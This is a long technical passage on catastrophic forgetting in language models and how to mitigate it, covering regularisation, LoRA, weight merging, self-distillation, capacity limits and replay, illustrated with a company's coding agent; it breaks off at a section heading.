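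Lucky guesses can look like forgetting. A model that guesses at random on two-choice questions both before and after training will seem to forget 25% of them. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract the share of questions expected to go from right to wrong by chance, which is (1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1) for questions with k options and accuracies of a before training and a′ after it. The table gives percentages of all questions after this correction.

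| Starting model | Further training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B base | Reasoning (QwQ) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | A small set of reasoning examples (s1.1) | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | A large set of code reasoning examples | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A large set of mathematics examples (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 |

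Most of the models forgot little or a moderate amount and gained more than they lost. The large losses came mainly from big, narrow datasets. Harmon and colleagues didn't separate SFT from reinforcement learning because the two gave similar results. That similarity is weak evidence against the controlled experiments, since the released models also differ in data, starting points and amount of training. But the results do show that SFT on a broad mixture can be fairly safe. A company's tickets are closer to the code-only data, though there are far fewer of them.

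### Where reinforcement learning forgets too

The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker when a model learns several tasks in a row. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images as well as text, on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts, one after another. They chose recent datasets that the model was less likely to have seen in pretraining.

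With GSPO, a relative of GRPO, accuracy averaged 70.1% when each task was tested straight after training on it, but only 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning lost less, about 14 points instead of 22, but a loss of that size would still be a serious problem for a deployed model. The GSPO model's average on general benchmarks also fell from 59.5% to 50.9%.

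Adding a KL penalty to GRPO made the model learn less and didn't reliably reduce forgetting across the three model sizes tested. Luo and colleagues point out that this penalty measures drift on the current task, so it can't detect drift on old inputs that look very different. The link reported in *RL's Razor* may therefore hold for a single round of training but fail over a year of varied work.

Drift on old inputs doesn't fully explain forgetting either. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. This is consistent with the bound Luo and colleagues proved, because a large divergence allows forgetting but doesn't require it. The reinforcement learning model also preserved 68%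 of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model used for science questions, compared with 52% for SFT. But the experiment used only one 3-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning started from the SFT version, so it wasn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

### Penalties on changing important weights

If old data isn't available, training can discourage changes to the weights that old tasks rely on. The standard method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), dates from 2017 and minimises

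L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σₖ Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ\*)²,

where θ\* is the set of weights before the update, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Fₖ is the importance of weight k. The importance is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the old task's outputs to a small change in that weight.

The penalty can favour a harmful update over a harmless one because it treats each weight separately. In the two-weight model, both weights are equally important to the old task, with F = 1. With λ = 1, the update that spoiled the old answer, which added 1.2 to a and 0.6 to b, has a penalty of 0.9. The harmless update, which added 3 to a and subtracted 3 from b, has a penalty of 9. A penalty that also tracked how the weights work together would assign 1.62 to the first update and zero to the second, but it needs a number for every pair of weights, which is impossible to store for a model with billions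 of them. Treating weights separately may partly explain why importance-weighted changes predicted forgetting so poorly in *RL's Razor*.

Luo and colleagues nevertheless got a good result with Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), an approximation that takes little compute. After each task, CPO marks the weights that moved the most and penalises further changes to them, on the theory that they probably matter to that task. It needs no old data. CPO raised final accuracy on their five tasks from 55.9% to 67.3%, and the model learned each new task almost as well as without it. The model's average on general benchmarks ended at 64.3%, above where it started.

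Final accuracy depended heavily on which weights were protected and how changes to them were penalised. It was only 56.2% when the same number of weights were chosen at random. It was 57.4% when the penalty used the square of each change, as EWC does, probably because a squared penalty allows many small changes that add up. CPO protects more weights after every task, and five tasks are too few to tell whether it would leave enough room for learning after hundreds.

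### Training fewer weights, and whether LoRA forgets less

Another way to limit forgetting is to change only a few weights, or to put new learning in separate ones. A sparse memory layer, for example, holds a large table of trainable entries, and each token uses only a few of them. Training can then update only the entries that matter most for the new data, which should limit interference as long as other knowledge doesn't depend on those entries.

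Some researchers have suggested that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small number of changed weights to rounding. Their models stored weights in a 16-bit format, which loses very small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the changes were no longer limited to a few weights, and the models performed just as well.

LoRA is the most common way to train a small number of weights. It adds two thin matrices, A and B, so a layer with fixed weights W computes (W + BA)x for an input x. This limits the rank of the update, but BA still changes the output for many old inputs. In the two-weight model, the harmful update lies along a single direction, so even the smallest LoRA could represent it.

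The best recent evidence for LoRA is *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026). BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, learned several tasks in sequence and forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning but only 0.6% with LoRA. But its final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5% against 59.5%), so it must have learned considerably less with LoRA.

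Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on some languages and tested its translation of others. They found no significant advantage for LoRA. The amount of data mattered more, with little forgetting after about 12,000 sentences per language pair but a great deal after 1.2 million. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found that ordinary LoRA substantially damaged earlier abilities. Adding a penalty for changing important weights reduced the damage, but the model then learned less, or learned more slowly.

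Older papers also disagree. One found that LoRA "learns less and forgets less", which is probably close to the truth, so a fair test has to compare methods after they have learned the new skill equally well. The evidence doesn't show a reliable advantage for LoRA on that basis. LoRA does have a practical advantage, because the company can keep the added weights separate and remove them to get the old model back exactly.

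### Merging old and new weights

A developer can also let the training do its damage and then average the result with the original:

θ_merged = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_new.

In the two-weight model, an equal mix gives a = 1.6 and b = 1.3, which halves the error on the old task but brings back half the error on the new one. A large network doesn't respond this simply, so a merged model can be better than this compromise or worse than both originals.

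Earlier work had found averaging model weights to be one of the best ways to preserve abilities during preference training. Harmon and colleagues had much less success merging pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Merging slightly improved OpenThinker, a reasoning model, but mixing even a small share of the original weights into a coding model made it worse. With OpenThinker3, the merged model often repeated words without reaching an answer. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the two sets of weights had drifted too far apart, and note that other researchers often merge eight or more models. Merging takes little enough compute for an automated system to try, but the system would have to test each merged model before using it.

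### Erased, or only harder to evoke

A model that fails an old test may still have the relevant knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that answer a question such as who was president of the United States and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with ordinary chat prompts, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

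Other researchers have tried to restore lost abilities. Hou and colleagues describe work by Zheng and others that found "spurious forgetting", in which the model loses some of its ability to do a task but keeps the underlying knowledge. Freezing the bottom layers of the network largely prevented it. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuned models misidentified the task a prompt called for, and a carefully chosen prompt restored the old behaviour. They also cite two papers that restored lost behaviours with a little retraining. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning restored abilities that SFT had damaged.

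If a short round of training brings back far more than its data contains, most of the ability must have survived in the weights. But not all forgetting is shown to be recoverable this way. In the two-weight model, the old answer of 2 can't be recovered from the final values of a and b. *RL's Razor* also found changes that go deeper than answer format. It compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, and the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 for similarity to the original, while the SFT model scored only 0.56. This doesn't prove that the SFT model lost information, since a network can rearrange information and still keep it.

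How the company repairs its agent depends on which of these has happened. If the agent has only stopped recognising when to use its database skills, a better prompt or a few practice queries might be enough. If the knowledge is gone, somebody has to supply it again or restore the old weights. Either way, the agent will keep writing bad queries until a test or a user reveals the problem.

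## Distilling a session's lessons into the weights

On-policy training protects old abilities fairly well, but RLVR, its usual form, needs tasks that can be checked automatically, and much of the coding agent's work can't be. The agent does get text, such as an error message, a reviewer's correction or an engineer's example, and it often does better as soon as that text is in its context. On-policy self-distillation uses this improvement as a training signal, teaching the model to act without the text as it would have acted with it.

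Patel proposes doing this with whole work sessions. An agent would work with its users for a week, and if it got a thumbs up at the end, the underlying model would train on what the agent had learned. He estimates that labs spend 30% to 50% of their computing power running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the models. He prefers self-distillation to RLVR because it needs no automatic check and gives a signal at every token. He also prefers it to SFT on the session's transcript, because people don't get better at a job by memorising every word of each day.

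### One update over three tokens

The same model plays two roles. The student has only the task x in its context, while the teacher also has the lesson c. Each round has three steps:

1. The student writes an answer y.
2. The teacher reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It doesn't write anything.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

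The loss to minimise is

L(θ) = the average, over answers the student writes, of Σₜ KL(qₜ‖pₜ),

where pₜ is the student's distribution over the next token at position t and qₜ is the teacher's. Training treats qₜ as fixed, because otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore the lesson.

Suppose a configuration language combines two files with the word "merge", where most languages would use "include", and an engineer corrects the model on this. The correction is in the teacher model's context but not the student's.

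| Next word | Student | Teacher | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| include | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| merge | 30% | 80% | 52% |
| import | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The update changes each word's logit, its raw score, in proportion to q − p. With a step size of 1, "merge" gains 0.5, "include" loses 0.5 and "import" stays the same. SFT on an example containing "merge" uses the same calculation with a teacher that is 100% certain, so it keeps raising the probability of "merge" until the alternatives have almost none left, while self-distillation stops when "merge" reaches 80%.

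If the student mistakenly writes "include" and carries on, the teacher has to comment on the text that follows, which it would hardly ever have written itself. Patel thinks this feedback is of little use and suggests having the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

### Learning from demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a version in which the lesson is an expert's answer to the same question. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. General ability in the table is the model's average score on six unrelated tests, which was 65.5% before training.

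| Task | Before | SFT | SDFT | General ability after SFT | General ability after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task and lost at most one point of general ability. When the researchers trained one model on all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT but lost each one with SFT once training moved on. They report these sequential results only on a relative scale, so we can't tell how many points either method lost.

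Another experiment compares several ways of getting documents with new facts into the weights. The documents are Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, depend on the articles without naming them.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
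| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT did almost as well as the model that had the article in its context, while training on the raw text barely worked. But the teacher's context held both the article and the correct answer to each question. When the teacher had only the article, SDFT got 75% of the answers fully right. Before the company could use SDFT on its manuals, a person or another model would have to write questions and answers about them, as GPT-5 did here.

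SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long, because the student has to generate its answers during training. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which had a text to refer to when the student did not. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly fixed this.

### Learning from error messages

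The coding agent will rarely have an expert's answer, but it often gets error messages. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use these messages as the lesson in self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The student attempts a task, and the teacher rereads the attempt with the resulting feedback in context. If another attempt at the same task succeeded, the teacher's context includes that attempt too.

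In one example, the model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Adding that feedback to the context changed the model's probabilities for its earlier answer mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token in the attempt the same credit. SDPO gives each possible token a credit of log(q/p), where q is its probability with the feedback in context and p is its probability without it. In the configuration example, this is +0.98 for "merge" and −1.79 for "include". SDPO can also learn when every attempt fails, which leaves GRPO with no signal.

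Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming contest problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. Training used half of each problem's tests and the final score used all of them, so the gains are on problems the model had practised. Average accuracy on other benchmarks fell slightly, from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO.

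Error messages alone produced more than half of this gain. In a shorter comparison, the model reached 39.9% when the teacher had only the messages, 42.6% when it had only the model's own successful attempts, and 48.3% when it had both.

### The model must be able to use the lesson

Self-distillation works only if the model can already use the lesson when it is in context. If the engineer's correction doesn't change the teacher's predictions, then q equals p and the student learns nothing from it. If the model misapplies the correction, training copies the mistake into the weights.

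The precondition clearly held in the tool-use task, where Qwen solved 42% of a set of examples unaided and all of them with a demonstration in context. Smaller models are worse at learning from context, and the method worked less well for them. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. SDPO likewise did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Self-distillation doesn't enlarge the model, but it seems to need one that is already large enough.

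The teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the task. Hübotter and colleagues took nine contest problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts, and trained a copy of the model on each problem using only its own failures. With one round of feedback in context, the teacher initially had a success rate of zero on most of the hard problems in the study. It could still identify tokens that looked wrong in a failed attempt, and many small corrections added up. Within 2,750 attempts, the model found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts without training and 35.6% when it kept the feedback in its context instead.

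In this rare direct comparison, putting lessons into the weights worked better than keeping them in context. But the context held only about 32,000 tokens of feedback and dropped the oldest once it was full, whereas newer models can hold a million tokens or more.

Self-distillation can also train a model to perform better than it first did with the lesson in context. In the contest experiment, the teacher began at 42.5% with feedback in context, and the student ended at 48.3% without it. The student can surpass the teacher's starting score because the teacher's weights follow the student's, so the teacher improves as well. This possible gain gives the company a reason to train the model instead of just keeping the notes. But according to Byrnes, some notes depend on concepts the model can't form by reading. A model given such notes would be a poor teacher, and it isn't clear that repeated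 rounds would help.

### Four tasks in a row

A deployed agent would need many updates. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. SDPO did much worse in this setting, although it led GRPO after each of the first two stages. The mathematics stage raised the model's AIME score from 32.71% to 56.42% with SDPO and to 44.67% with GRPO. After the science stage, SDPO scored 65.70% on science and GRPO scored 56.39%.

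By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model had fallen back to 34.38% on AIME. Its tool-use score was 9.93%, down from 48.90% before any training. The GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category. A version of SDPO with a fast-changing teacher collapsed after the third task, and its scores stayed near zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute some of these failures to an unstable teacher. After each step, the teacher's weights usually move a fraction α of the way towards the student's. A frozen teacher (α = 0) gradually goes out of date. A teacher that updates quickly picks up the student's latest errors and quirks, then passes them back at every token. In mathematics training with α = 5%, the model's average score over five tests fell from 67.4% at the start to 65.3% at the end.

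Their remedy is to move the teacher towards the student in a single jump every ten steps and keep it fixed in between. A jump of 40% covers about the same distance as ten steps of 5%, but it raised the average to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 72.9%, one point higher than a teacher that never changed.

This remedy might not have prevented the large losses in the four-task sequence. The model that fell to 9.93% on tool use had a frozen teacher, so a constantly changing target can't explain its decline. The remedy's results also come only from mathematics training.

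Another part of the explanation applies to frozen teachers too. In the previous section's example, where commands A and B both work, rewarding success moves the agent towards 80% A and 20% B, a KL divergence of 1 bit from where it started. But if the lesson in the teacher's context happens to use B, the teacher might favour 20% A and 80% B, which works equally often but is 2.2 bits away. Wang and colleagues prove that the teacher's target is usually further from the original model than the closest solution with the same success rate, and never closer. The student therefore learns the teacher's incidental tendencies even though it writes its own answers.

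The comparison with GRPO wasn't entirely even. The experiment followed the settings that Hübotter and colleagues recommend, so SDPO had ten times GRPO's learning rate and trained on four times as many questions per step. These larger updates may have caused some of the extra forgetting. The experiment still shows that good retention after one task is weak evidence about retention after four.

The damage also depended on how similar the tasks were. After training on a single subject, scores mostly improved on tests very close to it or very far from it, and fell most on moderately related tests. For example, mathematics training with SDPO lowered accuracy on graduate science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. Averaging the new weights equally with the old ones restored accuracy to 62.3% but lost some of the mathematics gains. If the same pattern holds at the company, training on the configuration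 language could harm the agent's ability to query databases more than its general knowledge.

### When it retains abilities and when it fails

Studies disagree about whether a frozen or a moving teacher is better. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, September 2026) offers an explanation based on 1,200 training runs with two small models. The student learned more as the teacher followed it more quickly, up to a point that depended on the task, and then learned less. A frozen teacher was nearly the best for tool use and chemistry. For arithmetic in base 9, a moving teacher added 42 points and reduced general ability by only 0.6 points. At the fastest rate tested, Qwen ended at or below its untrained accuracy on every task in the main comparison. Studies that chose different rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

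Base-9 arithmetic is hard for a model because it contradicts the model's habits, and a billing service that rounds in an unusual place might be hard for the same reason. On tasks like this, the student gained about eight points more when the teacher wrote the practice answers than when the student wrote its own. The student forgot almost the same amount either way, which is surprising given the earlier evidence for on-policy training. This may be because the teacher is the same model with a note in its context, so its answers are still fairly close to the student's.

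Zuin and colleagues also qualify the claim that self-distillation beats SFT. Most of their self-distillation settings caused less forgetting than SFT for the same amount of learning. But SFT usually produced the most learning, while lowering general ability by 3 to 21 points.

Unfamiliar facts can be a much bigger problem for SDFT than the results on disaster articles suggested. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained three models on questions about recent news. SDFT reached 6% to 10% accuracy, compared with 35% to 48% for SFT. It forgot less than SFT, but mainly because it had learned so little. Zhu and colleagues argue that when the student knows nothing about a subject, its answers start out wrong and the teacher's feedback on them is of little use.

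This conflicts with the 89% Shenfeld and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the teacher in the news experiment had only the correct answer in context, not the article. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher given only the answer was the weakest. They also tuned the settings for each method separately, while Zhu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods.

In Zhu and colleagues' alternative, the teacher and student both read the correct answer instead of one the student wrote. Accuracy on the news questions rose to between 38% and 46%, but the models forgot nearly as much as with SFT. The company may have to accept more forgetting to teach the agent entirely new facts, or keep those facts in written notes.

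Models that reason at length before answering can fail in a different way. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics problems with the full solution in the teacher's context. All five lost between 0.8 and 6.4 points on competition mathematics. This teacher assigns little probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model identifies a mistake, so the student learned to use them less. The trained models did about as well as before, or better, when they had to answer briefly, but they gained less from longer reasoning.

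The solution in the teacher's context seems to have caused the harm. A 1.7-billion-parameter student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher without the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had it. Giving the self-teacher only the final answer did less harm. The problem may be specific to long reasoning, since SDFT raised another thinking model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened its answers only slightly.

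*iSDFT* (Khamis, Ji and colleagues, 2026) limits the teacher's influence by replacing its distribution with a compromise proportional to p^(1−λ) · q^λ. With λ = 0.5, the target for "merge" in the three-word example would be 59% instead of 80%. The method sets λ separately for each token, gradually increases the teacher's influence during training, and adds a small penalty for moving away from the original model. After training on one task, scores on other tests fell by no more than half a point in 73% of cases, compared with 52% for the best competing method. But when a model learned tool use and then science, it lost 2.0 points on tool use, compared with 2.1 with ordinary SDFT.

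### From one lesson to a week of work

These experiments distilled far less than the week of work Patel has in mind. The lesson was usually a single demonstration, solution or error message, and the longest sequence had four tasks. A week's history would contain hundreds of lessons, some of them wrong, and a thumbs up at the end would count as approval of them all. Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback can stop SDPO from learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations and ordinary user conversations to future work.

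The company would therefore do better to choose the lessons individually. An engineer or another model could take a correction from the week's history and find past tickets where it matters, along with some where it doesn't. The agent would attempt those tickets with and without the correction in its context. If the correction helps, it is a reasonable candidate for training into the weights. If it doesn't, self-distillation has little improvement to transfer, and the company would have to rewrite the lesson or find another way to teach it.

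## How much new learning a model of fixed size can hold

If the company trains a few well-chosen lessons into its agent every week, after two years the agent will have several hundred in the same number of weights. Those weights can hold only so much, so new knowledge must eventually displace old knowledge. One company's facts would take up a tiny part of a large model's capacity. But nobody can yet measure how much of that capacity pretraining has already used, and small models trained on enormous amounts of text may have little left.

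### Two to four bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training it on random strings of tokens. These have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits it takes to write down the strings with the model's predictions than without them. This saving, which measures what the model has stored, grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8.

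In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much factual knowledge, such as the name of a country's capital, a model can store. They found a capacity of 2 bits of usable knowledge per parameter. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

A model with 70 billion parameters can therefore store 140 to 280 billion bits, or 17.5 to 35 GB. Its weights occupy 140 GB at 16 bits each, so its capacity is an eighth to a quarter of its size on disk.

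Suppose the company's tickets, reviews and documentation come to 10 million tokens in six months. If there are 128,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the whole record contains at most 170 million bits, or about 21 MB. That is about 0.1% of the lower estimate of capacity, and the true figure would be much smaller because real text is predictable.

These capacity figures are upper limits, because Morris and colleagues trained their models until the models could store no more. The figures don't show how much of its capacity a released model has already used.

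### Why the limit applies to facts more than to skills

A model can't work out an obscure fact from other facts it has stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. If the year lies between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits, and better reasoning doesn't lower that number. A billion such dates would fill about 4.5 billion parameters if each parameter stores 2 bits.

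A skill can take up much less space than a list of the problems it solves. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and takes about 20 million bits. Instructions for long multiplication fit on a page and also work for numbers outside the table. A network probably needs more space than a textbook to store the method, but it doesn't need extra space for each new problem.

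Li tested this difference with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. Over the same years, however, models of a given size improved greatly on standard benchmarks, and Li notes that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023. Developers have evidently found ways to fit skills, but not obscure facts, into fewer weights.

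The company's configuration language consists mostly of rules, so fluency in it should need little space. The billing service rounds amounts in an odd place, which is a fact the agent can look up in its notes. Nobody has measured a limit on skills comparable to bits per parameter. A model might also fail to learn a skill for reasons unrelated to storage, such as having too few layers for the computation.

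### Replay

Replay means mixing old material into new training, which recreates the joint training that worked for McCloskey and Cohen's network. Training then minimises

L = L_new + λL_replay,

where L_new is the error on the new data, L_replay measures how much the model has changed or worsened on old data, and λ sets how much the old data counts.

In the two-weight model described earlier, adding the old example to the training data would move the model to the weights that solve both tasks.

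The old data is usually hard to get, since a company that downloads an open model rarely gets the text it was pretrained on. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, have the model generate a substitute, because pretraining has taught it to produce text like its training data. They freeze a copy of the model before training and have it generate text given only a start-of-document marker. L_replay is the KL divergence between the predictions of the frozen copy and those of the model being trained, averaged over this text. Unlike the KL penalty in GRPO, L_replay measures drift on a sample of everything the model tends to write.

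In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add three-digit numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. With ordinary training, it lost each skill as it learned the next, but with self-generated replay it kept all four.

In a larger test, Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting general text. LoRA taught it less mathematics and caused more forgetting. Replay caused the least forgetting, and replaying text the model had generated worked about as well as replaying the original pretraining data.

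In the experiment closest to the company's problem, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips that was probably rare in its training data. Although already post-trained, the model still produced text resembling pretraining data when given only the opening marker, including a medical abstract and the start of a Python program. With self-generated replay, it learned from about 200,000 Verilog examples, and its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

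Replay can also increase forgetting. Marek and colleagues tried pretraining text from another developer as a substitute. When they trained Llama to predict this text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did without replay, perhaps because it was learning a second new thing. Llama forgot almost nothing when they used the text only to check that its predictions stayed the same.

The company could use this method to teach the model its configuration language. But text that resembles pretraining data may not exercise abilities that came from post-training, such as refusing dangerous requests, and the three tests didn't cover those abilities. The text also might not include many database queries, so the company could add past tickets involving them to the replay data.

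Replay can also shorten training. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. With replay, the small models could train at a high learning rate without the forgetting it usually causes.

### When there is no room left

Replay can't preserve every old answer while the model learns a new task if no setting of the weights gives all the right answers. Suppose the two-weight model must also keep its original answer of 3 for the input (1, 2). Only a = 1 and b = 1 give both old answers, so the model can't keep them and also learn the new task. With λ = 1, training settles at about a = 2.9 and b = −0.1. The new answer is then 5.7 instead of 6, and the old answers are 2.8 and 2.7 instead of 2 and 3. A larger λ reduces the errors in the old answers but increases the error in the new one.

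Marek and colleagues found the same trade-off in language models with 6 million parameters. They pretrained one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with replay. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. λ determined how much it gained and lost.

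The heavily trained models could still learn. In a related experiment with weak replay, every model reached the target level in Spanish, though with severe forgetting. With strong replay, the small or heavily trained models still hadn't reached that level after 100 passes through the data. They didn't have enough capacity to learn Spanish while keeping their English.

Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters. The only larger ones were the 205-million-parameter model and the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and most models learned only one new task. The evidence that replay works therefore extends to a small practical model, but the evidence that models run out of capacity comes from much smaller ones. Marek and colleagues also had no direct way to measure spare capacity, so they inferred it from model size and pretraining.

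### Why small models may have less room

Developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. According to Marek and colleagues, 7 to 20 tokens per parameter is the most efficient use of a pretraining budget, but some small models are trained on as many as 60,000. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter for the 8B model and 210 for the 70B. The 8B model has a capacity of 2 to 4 GB for the same material. It has probably packed that material more tightly, so a change to its weights is more likely to disturb something it has already learned.

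These ratios don't show that either model is full. Even the smaller model's ratio is well below the 17,000 tokens per parameter at which the test model had run out of room, and much internet text is repetitive.

Reaching the limit may not matter much either. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than they could memorise, the models began to replace details of individual passages with general patterns. A coding agent could lose the details of a million old forum posts without anyone noticing. But ordinary training doesn't discard details according to their value to the company. If the company plans to keep training its agent for years, it would be safer starting from a model with fewer pretraining tokens per parameter.

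### Whether larger models forget less

The evidence is mixed on whether extra capacity reduces forgetting, though in principle it should. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reported that forgetting increased with capacity. The other studies below found results ranging from a clear benefit to no benefit.

| Study | Models compared | New training | Effect of greater size |
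|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Niehues | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 and 7 billion parameters | Translation | Much less forgetting |
| Harmon and colleagues | Released models of several sizes | Instruction tuning | Less forgetting |
| Marek and colleagues | Small models with equal pretraining loss | Spanish | Less forgetting |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 3 to 14 billion | Chemistry, by SFT | No change in the trade-off |
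| Luo, Yang and colleagues | BLOOMZ, 1.1 to 7.1 billion | Five writing tasks in a row | More forgetting |

The tasks in the 2023 study included simplifying text and writing headlines. Over the sequence of tasks, scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by an average of 9.5% of the starting value for the smallest model and 18.4% for the largest. But most of the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and both models ended close to that. The smallest went from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. The largest lost more because it started with a higher score, as Luo, Yang and colleagues also suggest.

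Counting only points above 25%, the score expected from guessing, can reverse the result. On reading comprehension, another four-option test, the smallest model fell from 36.8% to 27.3%, losing about 81% of its advantage over guessing. The largest fell from 48.8% to 33.1%, losing about 66%. So this study gives little reason to think that larger models are more fragile.

Prior training mattered at least as much as size. LLaMA-7B's knowledge score fell by 34.6% on the same measure, while Alpaca, the same model after training on a broad set of instructions, lost only 18.1%. Mixing 10,000 general instructions into the new tasks, a simple kind of replay, also reduced LLaMA's forgetting. On one part of the knowledge test, its score fell from 34.7% to 30% with the added instructions and to 26.8% without them.

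In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues measured learning and forgetting together and found that the trade-off between them did not change with model size, which makes this result harder to explain away. Larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of those abilities in reaching high accuracy in chemistry. This test used only SFT, on answers written by another model. If forgetting depends mostly on how far those answers are from what the trained model would have written, extra size may not help much. The paper did not test whether size would help with on-policy training.

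The amount of new data also differed between studies. Liu and Niehues found that the ratio of model size to new data was more informative about forgetting than either alone, and that small models trained on large datasets forgot the most. Harmon and colleagues examined released models and found that larger ones forgot less after instruction tuning. When instruction-tuned models were then given heavy reasoning training, no single factor explained the losses.

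*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation, based on networks that classify images. A network can learn a task by making new use of features it already detects ("lazy" learning) or by changing the features themselves ("rich" learning). Wider networks forgot less under a common setup in which features change less as width increases, but width made no difference to how much they forgot under another setup, in which features change by the same amount at every width.

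Greater size therefore reduced forgetting only when it made learning lazier, meaning that the network changed its features less. But when all the data was available at once, networks that changed their features more performed better. Fluency in an unfamiliar language might require new features, in which case a larger model would be no better protected against forgetting. This is a guess, because Graldi and colleagues didn't test language models.

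Marek and colleagues found that replay reduced forgetting far more than additional parameters did, which is encouraging for a company that wants to avoid a larger model. Replay also took fairly little extra compute, since the replay batches in most of their experiments were only a quarter the size of the batches of new data.

### Losing the ability to learn

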